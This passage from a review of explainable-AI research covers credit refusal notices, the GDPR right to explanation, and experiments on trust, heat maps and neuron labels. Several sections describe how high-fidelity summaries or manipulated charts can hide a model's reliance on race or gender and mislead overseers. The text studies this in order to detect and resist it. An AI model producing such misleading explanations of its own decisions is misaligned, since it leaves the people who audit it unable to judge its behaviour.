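The comment also doesn't explain how to count related factors. If the refused applicant's letter gave four reasons, it would name income, debt, missed payments and one of the four location features. Together, these reasons account for 1.8 of the 2.7 negative points. The applicant would at least learn that location played a part, but it would look like the least important of the four reasons.

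The CFPB accepts more than one method for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below all applicants. The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose that an applicant received these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
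|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Income | 10 | 25 | 28 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on repayment history and 15 behind on income, so income comes first. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 25 and 18, so repayment history comes first. The first comparison is closer to the contrast Miller describes, because it concerns what separated the applicant from approval. Lenders can choose either, and an applicant who doesn't know which one the lender used can't tell what "principal" means in the letter.

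A notice can also leave out the direction of an effect. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender that penalised short residence and one that penalised long residence could therefore send the same notice. By the two-model test, the notice is unsafe for judging whether staying longer at the same address would have helped.

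Lenders must name factors that the system actually scored, which protects applicants against some misleading reasons. This applies even if a factor's connection with repayment is not obvious, as in the regulator's example of a car's age. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it. These requirements address the accuracy of the reasons in the letter, but they do less to help an applicant whose letter gives several accurate reasons and leaves out the combination of smaller ones that mattered most.

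The duty to give reasons was still in force in 2026, although the guidance and the law around it had changed. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms and, on the same day, a circular on the proper use of its sample forms for refusal notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In April 2026 it published a new rule on credit discrimination, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which did not amend the section on notices. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes it.

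The new rule affects what an applicant could do with information about location. In the regulator's reading, the law no longer covers neutral practices merely because they harm a protected group. A neutral criterion breaks the law only if it stands in for a characteristic such as race and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that basis. An applicant who suspects this would first have to find out that location counted, and would not find this in the three-reason letter.

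Opponents have challenged the rule in at least two federal courts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations filed on 29 October. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, also reports a pending case in the District of Columbia. The rule did not change the section on notices, so striking down the rule would not change what lenders must include in them.

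Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that Colorado, by contrast, will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct mistakes, from 1 January 2027. The refused applicant would then see the four location features, but a list of data does not show how much each item counted. The applicant would still need attributions or some other explanation to learn that location had taken away more points than income.

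### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

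The agency told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not let her understand how the agency had reached its prediction. A second court, in Vienna, later saw clear signs that the information was false, because it showed CK to have a very good credit standing. If the Vienna court was right, the agency had described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal, because leaving out some of the reasons would not make a bad score look like a good one.

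An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the agency give CK nearly the whole calculation: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The agency would also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

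The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list, but it held that CK could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency's real assessment differed from the result it gave CK, it would have to explain the difference.

A letter that named only income, debt and missed payments would probably fall short of this standard. The judges require an explanation that lets people understand which of their personal data the system used, and the refused applicant could not learn from the letter that the system had used location. The American comment does not require this for factors that were not principal reasons. But the judges did not specify how much detail a company may leave out for brevity, so European companies also have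 to filter their explanations, with less guidance on how to do it.

The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same limits. An applicant who reads that an extra 5,000 euros of income would have secured approval learns something useful about income, but can't tell whether the model also relied on location, because it could have produced the same letter either way.

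Companies that regard part of the explanation as a trade secret, or as other people's personal data, must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore compare the short explanation with the fuller record behind it. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

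The blog article *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) still treated the judgment as the current law in November 2026. It also describes several papers from 2026 that give reasons to doubt how much the right achieves in practice. In one of them, three researchers in Germany show that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. Better filtering would not remove that limit, because all eight of the refused applicant's attributions would be the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan.

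## Why a highly accurate summary can still mislead

A summary can match a model's decisions very closely without using the same information as the model. Suppose that a lender publishes a short list of rules and reports that they give the same decision as its model for 98% of applicants. Even if the model relies on race, the rules can leave race out when other features carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, point out that explanation methods that aim for high fidelity assume an accurate summary must use the same information as the model.

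### Two rules that never disagree

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features. Let *x₁* be a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0, and let *x₂* always equal *x₁*. The model and its summary are:

- model: output 1 if *x₂* ≥ 0, otherwise 0
- summary: output 1 if *x₁* ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The two rules agree on every case, so the summary has 100% fidelity. But it relies on *x₁*, which the model never uses, and omits *x₂*, which the model does use. If the model should not use *x₂* and readers approve of using *x₁*, the summary makes an unacceptable model look acceptable.

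The rules would give different predictions if *x₁* were 1 and *x₂* were −1. No such case occurs, so measuring fidelity on real cases cannot reveal the difference. Someone who can run the model on made-up inputs could find it by changing one feature at a time.

Real features seldom match perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. It depends on three quantities:

- *L* is the share of cases on which the best readable summary disagrees with the model.
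- *ε_R* is the share on which the model disagrees with the best substitute model that avoids the forbidden features and uses the ones readers want.
- *ε_A* is the extra error from applying the same restrictions to a readable summary of the substitute.

Some readable summary then meets the restrictions and disagrees with the original model on at most *L* + 2*ε_R* + *ε_A* of cases. If *L* and *ε_R* are each 1% and *ε_A* is 0.5%, the summary has a fidelity of at least 96.5%. The value of *ε_R* is small when a model can work out the forbidden features from the remaining ones, such as a postcode.

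### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such summaries mislead people in a study of 47 law students familiar with bail decisions in the United States. A judge should release a defendant before trial only if they are unlikely to flee or commit another crime. The researchers had records of about 32,000 released defendants, with 37 features for each, and asked the students which features a model should use. The students most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and to exclude race and gender.

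The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether defendants would flee or reoffend. The model consisted of if-then rules that people could read directly. One rule classified African-American men who did not pay rent as risky.

Three summaries of the model used the same kind of rules. In one summary, a defendant facing a felony charge counted as risky if they had failed to appear in court before and had at least one previous arrest. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one summary with its fidelity, chosen at random. The researchers warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes. The students then answered yes or no when asked whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it", and explained why.

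| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Features the students wanted | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | named | absent | 9.1% |
| Summary | 98.9% | named | named | 10% |
| Summary | 97.3% | absent | absent | 70% |
| Summary | 98.2% | absent | named | 88% |

The groups were small. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give their sizes, but the percentages fit 1 student out of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9, for a total of 40 students rather than 41. If those counts are right, 15 of the 19 students whose summary omitted race and gender trusted the model, compared with 2 of the 21 whose summary named them. Chance alone would produce such a large gap about once in 100,000 experiments, so it is unlikely to explain the main result. But chance would favour the second summary by at least as much as the observed difference between 70% and 88% about a third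 of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that naming the features students wanted increased their trust.

Another objection is that the researchers designed both the model and the summaries to mislead. The experiment shows that a high-fidelity summary can fool people, but not how often ordinary methods produce such misleading summaries. Of the three summaries, the one with the highest fidelity named race and gender. However, its fidelity was only 0.7 percentage points higher than that of the summary that 88% trusted, and a developer might well accept that small loss in fidelity for rules that readers find more familiar.

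A single yes-or-no question is also a crude measure, because the answer mixes what the students believed about this model with how willing they were to deploy any model. The students were not asked whether they thought the model used race. Their written reasons help fill this gap, since those reasons mostly depended on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. Low trust was the right response to this model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) likewise found that people who better understood a biased model trusted it less.

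The remaining six students could explore several summaries interactively. For example, they could ask how the model treated defendants of different races and receive rules arranged by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that access to more than one summary can protect readers. Readers still have to think to ask about race, and the company has to let them ask.

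### Later tests with biased models

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports a related test, though not a replication. The model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. All 83 participants saw candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and a note on who had built it. One group also saw accuracy figures. Another saw those figures, charts of each candidate's features, and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

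Participants who saw everything agreed with the model on 83% of candidates, compared with 70% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least. Ratings of the model's overall bias did not differ significantly, but 12 of the 28 people who saw the least noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Nobody described the rule correctly. Here the extra material misled people even though it did not include a false rule.

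*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested correlated features more directly, with 350 participants. Its loan models disadvantaged women either through gender or through the applicant's university, because some were women's colleges. Seeing how much each feature contributed helped participants recognise the unfairness when the list included gender, but not when it included the university without gender. After some participants with these explanations learned that the model favoured men and which universities were associated with women, they recognised the unfairness more often and made fairer decisions. A lender could add the same information to its summary.

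### The dispute over COMPAS

A summary can also name a feature that the model does not use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

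A made-up score illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that a program gives 0 points to people with no previous arrests and 4 points to everyone else. In group A, half the people have no arrests and half have two. In group B, everyone has one. The following formula gives the correct score for every person:

score = 2 × number of arrests + 2 if the person is in group B

A reader would conclude that the program adds two points for belonging to group B, although it never uses group membership. The extra term only compensates for fitting a straight line to a score that jumps at the first arrest.

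This possibility does not show that COMPAS is fair. Its formula is secret, and Rudin claims only that it might not use race. A score calculated without race can still disadvantage a group through features correlated with race. Researchers can check for that by comparing scores and error rates between groups, without explaining how the program works.

Rudin also argues that a summary with 90% fidelity gives a wrong explanation in a tenth of cases, and that readers cannot trust any of its explanations if they don't know which ones are wrong. This argument is weaker than the one about correlated features, because someone who wants a rough description of a model may accept errors in a tenth of cases. The made-up score shows that even perfect agreement with a model does not identify the features it uses.

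Rudin suggests calling such summaries "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Those names would be more accurate, but the bail experiment gives reason to doubt that they would keep readers from being misled. The students had read a warning that the rules showed only correlations, yet most of those whose summary omitted race and gender still trusted the model.

Rudin mainly proposes using models that people can read directly when the stakes are high. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. This is a reason to replace COMPAS, but it doesn't show how COMPAS works, because equally accurate models can use different features. The bail experiment partly supports the proposal, since nearly all the students who could read the discriminatory model rejected it. Rudin's evidence is strongest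 for tables of meaningful features, such as criminal records. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder even to define for models that use images.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

The danger of a misleading summary also depends on who chooses it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *cooperative* settings, in which the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from *adversarial* settings, in which their interests conflict. Developers looking for a fault in their own model are in a cooperative setting. A bank and an applicant who wants to contest its refusal are in an adversarial one, because the applicant may use the explanation against the bank.

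Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank's explanation cannot settle such a dispute, even if the bank calculates it correctly, because a complex model has no single correct explanation for a court to check it against. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the data to compare the applicant with and the model itself, and it can reasonably defend many of these choices. On a diabetes dataset, for example, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. On German credit data, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. People can also build models to deceive explanation methods.

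An independent examiner must be able to run the model to check whether the bank's explanations reflect its behavior. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with this access can ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups. Access to the source code would help the examiner detect manipulation but would not establish which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

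This is a strong argument against using a bank's explanations as evidence that its model is fair. It applies less well when an applicant wants to correct a mistake. If a refusal letter mentions a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can challenge the error regardless of the bank's motives.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a technical solution to part of the problem. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment that ties it to one model without revealing the weights. With each decision, it provides a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the applicant verify that the bank correctly ran an agreed version of LIME on that model. In tests on neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds.

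The proof stops the bank from inventing an explanation or producing one with a different model. But before making the commitment, the bank can still choose a model and settings that give harmless-looking explanations. A proof of correct calculation also wouldn't solve the problem in the bail experiment, because the fidelity figures there were already correct.

Applicants might instead pool their decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. If an explanation gives a simple, accurate rule for applicants within a certain range of incomes and debts, that rule should fit the decisions other applicants in the range received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that the number of cases needed for a reliable check can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest range. If that share is one in a million,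 applicants may need around a million cases.

The ranges can be much smaller than that. In an artificial example with *d* features, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that for some inputs, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its range or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−*d*) of all cases. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. Their analysis does not cover Shapley values, and they accept that some explanations for tabular data with few features can be checked this way. They conclude that an auditor of a complex model with many features needs more access to the model.

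The negative results from Günther and colleagues apply even when the provider of an explanation is honest. Günther and colleagues also conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, describes a talk in which von Luxburg illustrated the difficulty with an extension of Shapley values that includes interactions between features. This extension can represent a model exactly if it includes all the interactions the model uses, but with 30 features there are more than a billion possible combinations.

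A known limit on the model's complexity would make its explanations more informative, but in a dispute, someone other than the bank would have to verify that limit.

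## Whether simpler explanations help or mislead users of prediction models

In the bail experiment, most of the law students whose summary left out race and gender trusted a model that used both. Besides trust, an explanation may affect whether users can predict the model's output, whether they notice its errors, and whether they make better decisions.

One of these outcomes can improve while another worsens. If a model is right 80% of the time, people who accept every output will also be right 80% of the time but notice none of its errors. People may also correctly predict a model's wrong output but miss the error because they would make it themselves. Trust itself includes both what people say about a model and how closely they follow it.

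### A formula that distracted people from the model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Everyone with a model saw the same eight facts about each flat and almost always the same prediction. For some participants, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while for others it used all eight facts. Some saw the model's formula and others only its output. The formula was a simple sum in which each bathroom, for example, added $350,000.

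The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. For each of 12 flats, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated three quantities:

- simulation error = |*m* − *g*|
- deviation = |*m* − *e*|
- prediction error = |*a* − *e*|

Here *m* is the model's prediction, *g* the participant's guess at that prediction, *e* the participant's own estimate and *a* the actual price. A small deviation is good when the model is right and bad when the model is wrong.

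On ten ordinary flats, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates followed the model no more closely than those of people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped, because participants' estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

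The last two flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the price much too high. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who saw only the output. The result was less clear for the other flat, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices typical of the United States, gave much the same results. A short formula therefore helped people predict the model's output, but a formula of either length made it harder for them to correct the model's worst mistake.

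Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who didn't. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants read a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model's price if they hadn't read the warning, but it made no significant difference if they had.

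These experiments give only limited support for cutting explanations short. The two-feature formula fully described a model that used only two features. If the researchers had shown two lines of the eight-feature formula, the other six features would still have affected the output, and participants could not have allowed for them. The number of features also had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistakes. However, looking back at the first two experiments, the researchers found that people who saw the eight-feature formula had done worst at predicting both the model's output and the prices, so too much detail can do harm.

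### Heat maps and what people look for

A heat map gives people no formula to apply to a new picture. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether an image classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants saw 12 similar ones with the classifier's results, and half the participants also saw heat maps of those 12. Those who saw heat maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not and 50% for guessing. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

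The classifier was wrong on 8 of the 14 pictures, but participants expected it to be right two thirds of the time. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79% of its outputs when it found an animal that was there, 47% when it found one that was not, and 37% when it missed one. The researchers did not design the study to compare types of error, so these figures are only a hint that people with heat maps may still fail to predict a classifier's mistakes.

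Heat maps had a clearer effect on what people thought the classifier responded to. When participants saw heat maps, 84% of the features they named were things a heat map can mark, such as ears, legs or an outline. Without heat maps, the share was 55%, and people mentioned the background or colours more often. A classifier may also respond to contrast or lighting, but a heat map cannot mark these because they are properties of the whole image. Heat maps therefore filter out some possible causes, and readers may stop considering them.

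In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine learning experience two tasks that a developer might face. The first was to compare two detectors of trains and buses, one of which had learned from mislabelled pictures and responded to cars, vans and lorries instead. The second was to predict whether blurring part of a picture would change a detector's answer. Some participants saw ordinary heat maps, and some saw artificial "oracle" maps designed to reveal the answer. No type of map significantly improved accuracy on either task.

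The study is weak evidence that heat maps are useless, because its percentages are consistent with groups of only six people. On the first task, accuracy was 68% without maps. With maps from one ordinary method, accuracy was 80% when people saw them only while learning about the detectors, and 49% when they also saw them during the test.

Participants' descriptions of the detectors are more informative, though they come from the same small groups. On the first task, 42% of people with oracle maps mentioned that one detector responded to other vehicles, compared with 17% of people without maps. On the second task, if the detector found no train or bus in the original picture, blurring did not make it find one. Of the people without maps, 83% described this simple pattern, compared with 13% of those with ordinary maps. One person with heat maps decided instead that the detector had trouble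 with vehicles seen at an angle. The maps may have led people to look for explanations in the details of single pictures and miss a pattern in the outputs.

### Highlighting the words that readers consider relevant

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests a filter more directly than the other studies in this group. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They saw a classifier's prediction and a LIME explanation that highlighted words in the review. For some participants, the researchers greyed out words that a second model predicted people would consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "to". The study compared this filtered explanation with the original.

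In the second of two experiments, 161 people took part, and the filter relied on the opinions of people from the first. About half of the participants judged a random selection of reviews:

| | Original highlights | Filtered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the classifier when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Followed the classifier when it was right | 94% | 95% |

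The last row follows from the other figures because the classifier was right about exactly half of the reviews. It shows that, with the filter, people rejected more of the classifier's errors and still accepted nearly all of its correct answers, so the filter did not simply make them more sceptical.

The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The classifier was normally about 80% accurate, and at that rate the same behaviour would raise participants' accuracy from about 86% to 90%. The result also depended on which reviews participants judged. The filter did not help the other half of the participants, who judged a fixed set of 20. It also did not significantly improve accuracy in the first experiment, in which 118 people judged the same 20 reviews. In that experiment, the people shown filtered highlights had supplied their own opinions about which words were relevant. Most mistakes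 on that set of reviews came from two of them, so Lai and colleagues consider it unrepresentative.

The first experiment also showed that such a filter depends heavily on the information used to build it. Participants who criticised the classifier's highlights approved an average of 52 different words, while those who had to list important words themselves named only 11, most of them positive. The filter built from these lists sometimes greyed out useful words such as "best".

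Lai and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the improvement. In reviews that the classifier got wrong, the filter raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 36% to 44%. Participants could thus learn more about the review from the remaining highlights, but these represented the classifier less faithfully, because it had also responded to the greyed-out words. A developer investigating the classifier's mistakes would most need to see the greyed-out words.

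People with filtered highlights nevertheless said they understood the classifier better, on both the fixed and random sets of reviews. The researchers measured this with a single rating and did not test whether participants could predict the classifier's output. The filter improved decisions on one of the sets, but its effect on actual understanding is unknown.

### Trust in charts and empty reasons

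An explanation may raise trust even if it has no content. In a psychology experiment, a stranger with a few pages to copy asked to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. People agreed 60% of the time when the stranger gave no reason, 94% when the stranger claimed to be in a hurry, and 93% when the stranger said only that they had to make copies.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with an app that recommended meals. Thirty people planned a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw explanations that described calories, nutritional values and the app's certainty.

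Trust ratings were similar with empty and informative explanations, and mostly higher than with no explanation. Four of the ten people given empty explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten given informative ones, but none of the ten given no explanation did. Chance alone would produce a gap of four to zero between groups of this size about 9% of the time. Even the informative explanations didn't describe a real calculation, because the researchers had only simulated the app's recommendations.

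In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and those given plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI. This may be because a specific explanation, unlike an empty one, gives people something to disagree with. Participants also tended to stick to their own intuitions about the songs.

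Professional training does not prevent misplaced trust. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists examining a model that predicted people's incomes. Some used SHAP charts, and others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so charts of the curves show the model itself. The researchers had planted common faults in the data and the task. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age.

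On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of the 11 noticed something wrong with the ages. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Depending on the chart, between 2% and 6% could accurately describe what its scores represented, and about half did not understand them at all. Some saw charts manipulated to show the least important features as the most important. The manipulation lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable but did not significantly change how ready for use they thought it was. If the survey had measured only confidence, the charts would have seemed to help people spot the problem.

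More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. Participants understood the charts of the additive model better than those from SHAP and found them easier to read. But every participant had charts of some kind, so the study cannot show whether people would have trusted the model less without them.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments on classification tasks. People performed better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations were not the main reason for the improvement. The type of explanation also made little difference, and the estimated effect of explanations varied with the studies' risk of bias. Similarly, in the experiments on flats, having a model helped with ordinary flats,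 and how the researchers presented it mattered much less.

There is less evidence about how trust affects behaviour. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covered 90 studies, of which 60 relied mainly on surveys and questionnaires and 30 on methods such as interviews and observation. The participants who felt more confident in the two-feature formula showed that people can report more trust without acting differently.

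Newer experiments that measure behaviour often find that explanations make people follow a model more, whether or not it is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made 6,400 decisions with help from AI predictions. They followed the predictions more often with a neutral written explanation than without one. Extremely persuasive wording seemed to have less effect, perhaps because people did not find it convincing.

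*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an explanation from that of a prediction by showing participants the prediction first. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The study found no sign that explanations help people catch errors, though its sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

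Wrong advice can cause much of the harm even without an explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares experienced tutors with people recruited online on decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than those who did not, whether it came as a label alone, with written reasons or with highlighted text. With only the label, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and the online recruits in 75.5%. Expertise gave some protection, but the groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave written reasons alone.

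*Show me the evidence* (2026) found a more encouraging result in fact-checking. It tested explanations that extracted relevant passages from the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. Earlier fact-checking studies found that general summaries could persuade readers of false conclusions. Passages from the evidence may be safer because readers can check them for inconsistencies, although the researchers warn that a biased selection could also be very persuasive.

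Relying on a model too little also makes people's predictions worse. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people predicting house prices tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI. They chose when to follow it, so some of the difference may come from differences between the houses. But the experiments on flats, which compared everyone's estimates with the model's, also found that people would have done better on average by accepting its predictions.

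The newer results broadly support the older finding that explanations add little to the accuracy of people's decisions on average and can increase reliance on wrong advice. Most of these comparisons are between an explanation and none, so they do not show whether a shorter explanation works better than a fuller one.

### Pairing explanations

Some researchers propose to correct misreadings by adding a second explanation instead of lengthening the first. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, recommend choosing one that answers the question readers are likely to get wrong. It should add new information, but the two should overlap enough for readers to connect them. The researchers express the information that an explanation *Y* adds to an explanation *X* as

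gain = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in *Y* and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part it shares with *X*. They suggest estimating *H* from properties such as length and the number of features, but do not calculate it for any real explanation.

One of their recommended pairs is a list of attributions with a counterfactual. In the earlier example of the salaried applicant who was refused a short loan, the counterfactual would show that asking for a long loan is enough to get approved, and the attributions would show that the good repayment record counted in the applicant's favour. But even together, they would not show that the applicant would be refused again after also changing jobs.

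Xuan and colleagues leave tests on people to future work. The zebra experiment by Schrouff and colleagues offers only indirect support, because no group saw local explanations alone. Cau and Spano studied several styles of explanation in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (2025). Their research group, CG3HCI, concludes in its summary, *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), that combining styles "may be more effective" than using one. Neither study tested whether a second explanation corrects a particular misreading of the first.

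### Details on demand and warnings

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until the user asks for it, but they did not test this. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports a test of a related idea, an assistant that people could ask about a model's predictions. The explanation interfaces increased people's trust and their sense of understanding, and the researchers conclude that this is partly why people also relied more on wrong advice. Participants who showed that they understood the features made better decisions. In the bail experiment, by contrast, the few students who could explore several summaries mostly distrusted the model. Being able to ask for details may help people who know what to look for but may make others overconfident.

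Telling readers what an explanation leaves out seems simpler. Xuan and colleagues object that there is too much to list and that a long list would overwhelm people, though they did not test this either. The evidence suggests specific information works better than a general caution. In the bail experiment, a general warning about correlations did little to protect the students, whereas in the loan study by Goyal and colleagues, specific facts about the model's bias helped people recognise unfairness. Neither study tested a line such as "other factors, −1.2 and +1.2", which would give the size of what a refusal letter omits.

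The greyed-out words in the film reviews may have worked as a notice of this kind. Lai and colleagues suggest that these words could show readers where the classifier's reasoning differed from their own. If so, some of the benefit came from marking the irrelevant words instead of removing them. The study did not include a group with the highlights deleted completely, which could have tested this.

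The warning about unusual flats is better supported than any of these remedies, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues assigned it at random in an experiment with 800 people. It left the explanation unchanged and directed readers' attention to the case in front of them. However, the researchers had picked out the unusual flats themselves. In practice, a second model would have to find such cases and would miss some, and the experiment did not test how people respond to an unusual flat that the warnings miss.

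## Chosen examples and pruned diagrams of a network's internals

Attributions and surrogates relate a model's outputs to its inputs. Researchers study the units inside the network to learn what happens in between. Almost everything people read about these units has been filtered.

Each number in a layer's activation belongs to one *neuron*. Researchers usually label a neuron in four steps:

1. Run a large collection of texts or images through the network.
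2. Record the neuron's value for each one.
3. Pick out the few inputs with the highest values, the neuron's *top-activating examples*.
4. Name what these examples have in common.

If the ten sentences a neuron responds to most strongly are all about music, the neuron gets the label "music". But those ten are only 0.006% of the 164,246 sentences in a standard collection of questions from the website Quora. The label leaves out how the neuron responds to the rest, and to other kinds of text. Suppose one neuron responds only to music, while another responds strongly to music and moderately to dates. Both could have the same top ten in a collection with plenty of music, but the second would look like a date detector in a collection of history books.

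*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from an image network. Generated pictures with the highest values for one unit consistently contained a tennis ball. Those with lower values mostly showed green surfaces and court-like painted lines, often with no clear ball.

### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend entirely on which collection of text is searched for examples. BERT is an older language model whose final layer represents a sentence by 768 numbers. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, such as the day an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. In novels, they described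 characters taking a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

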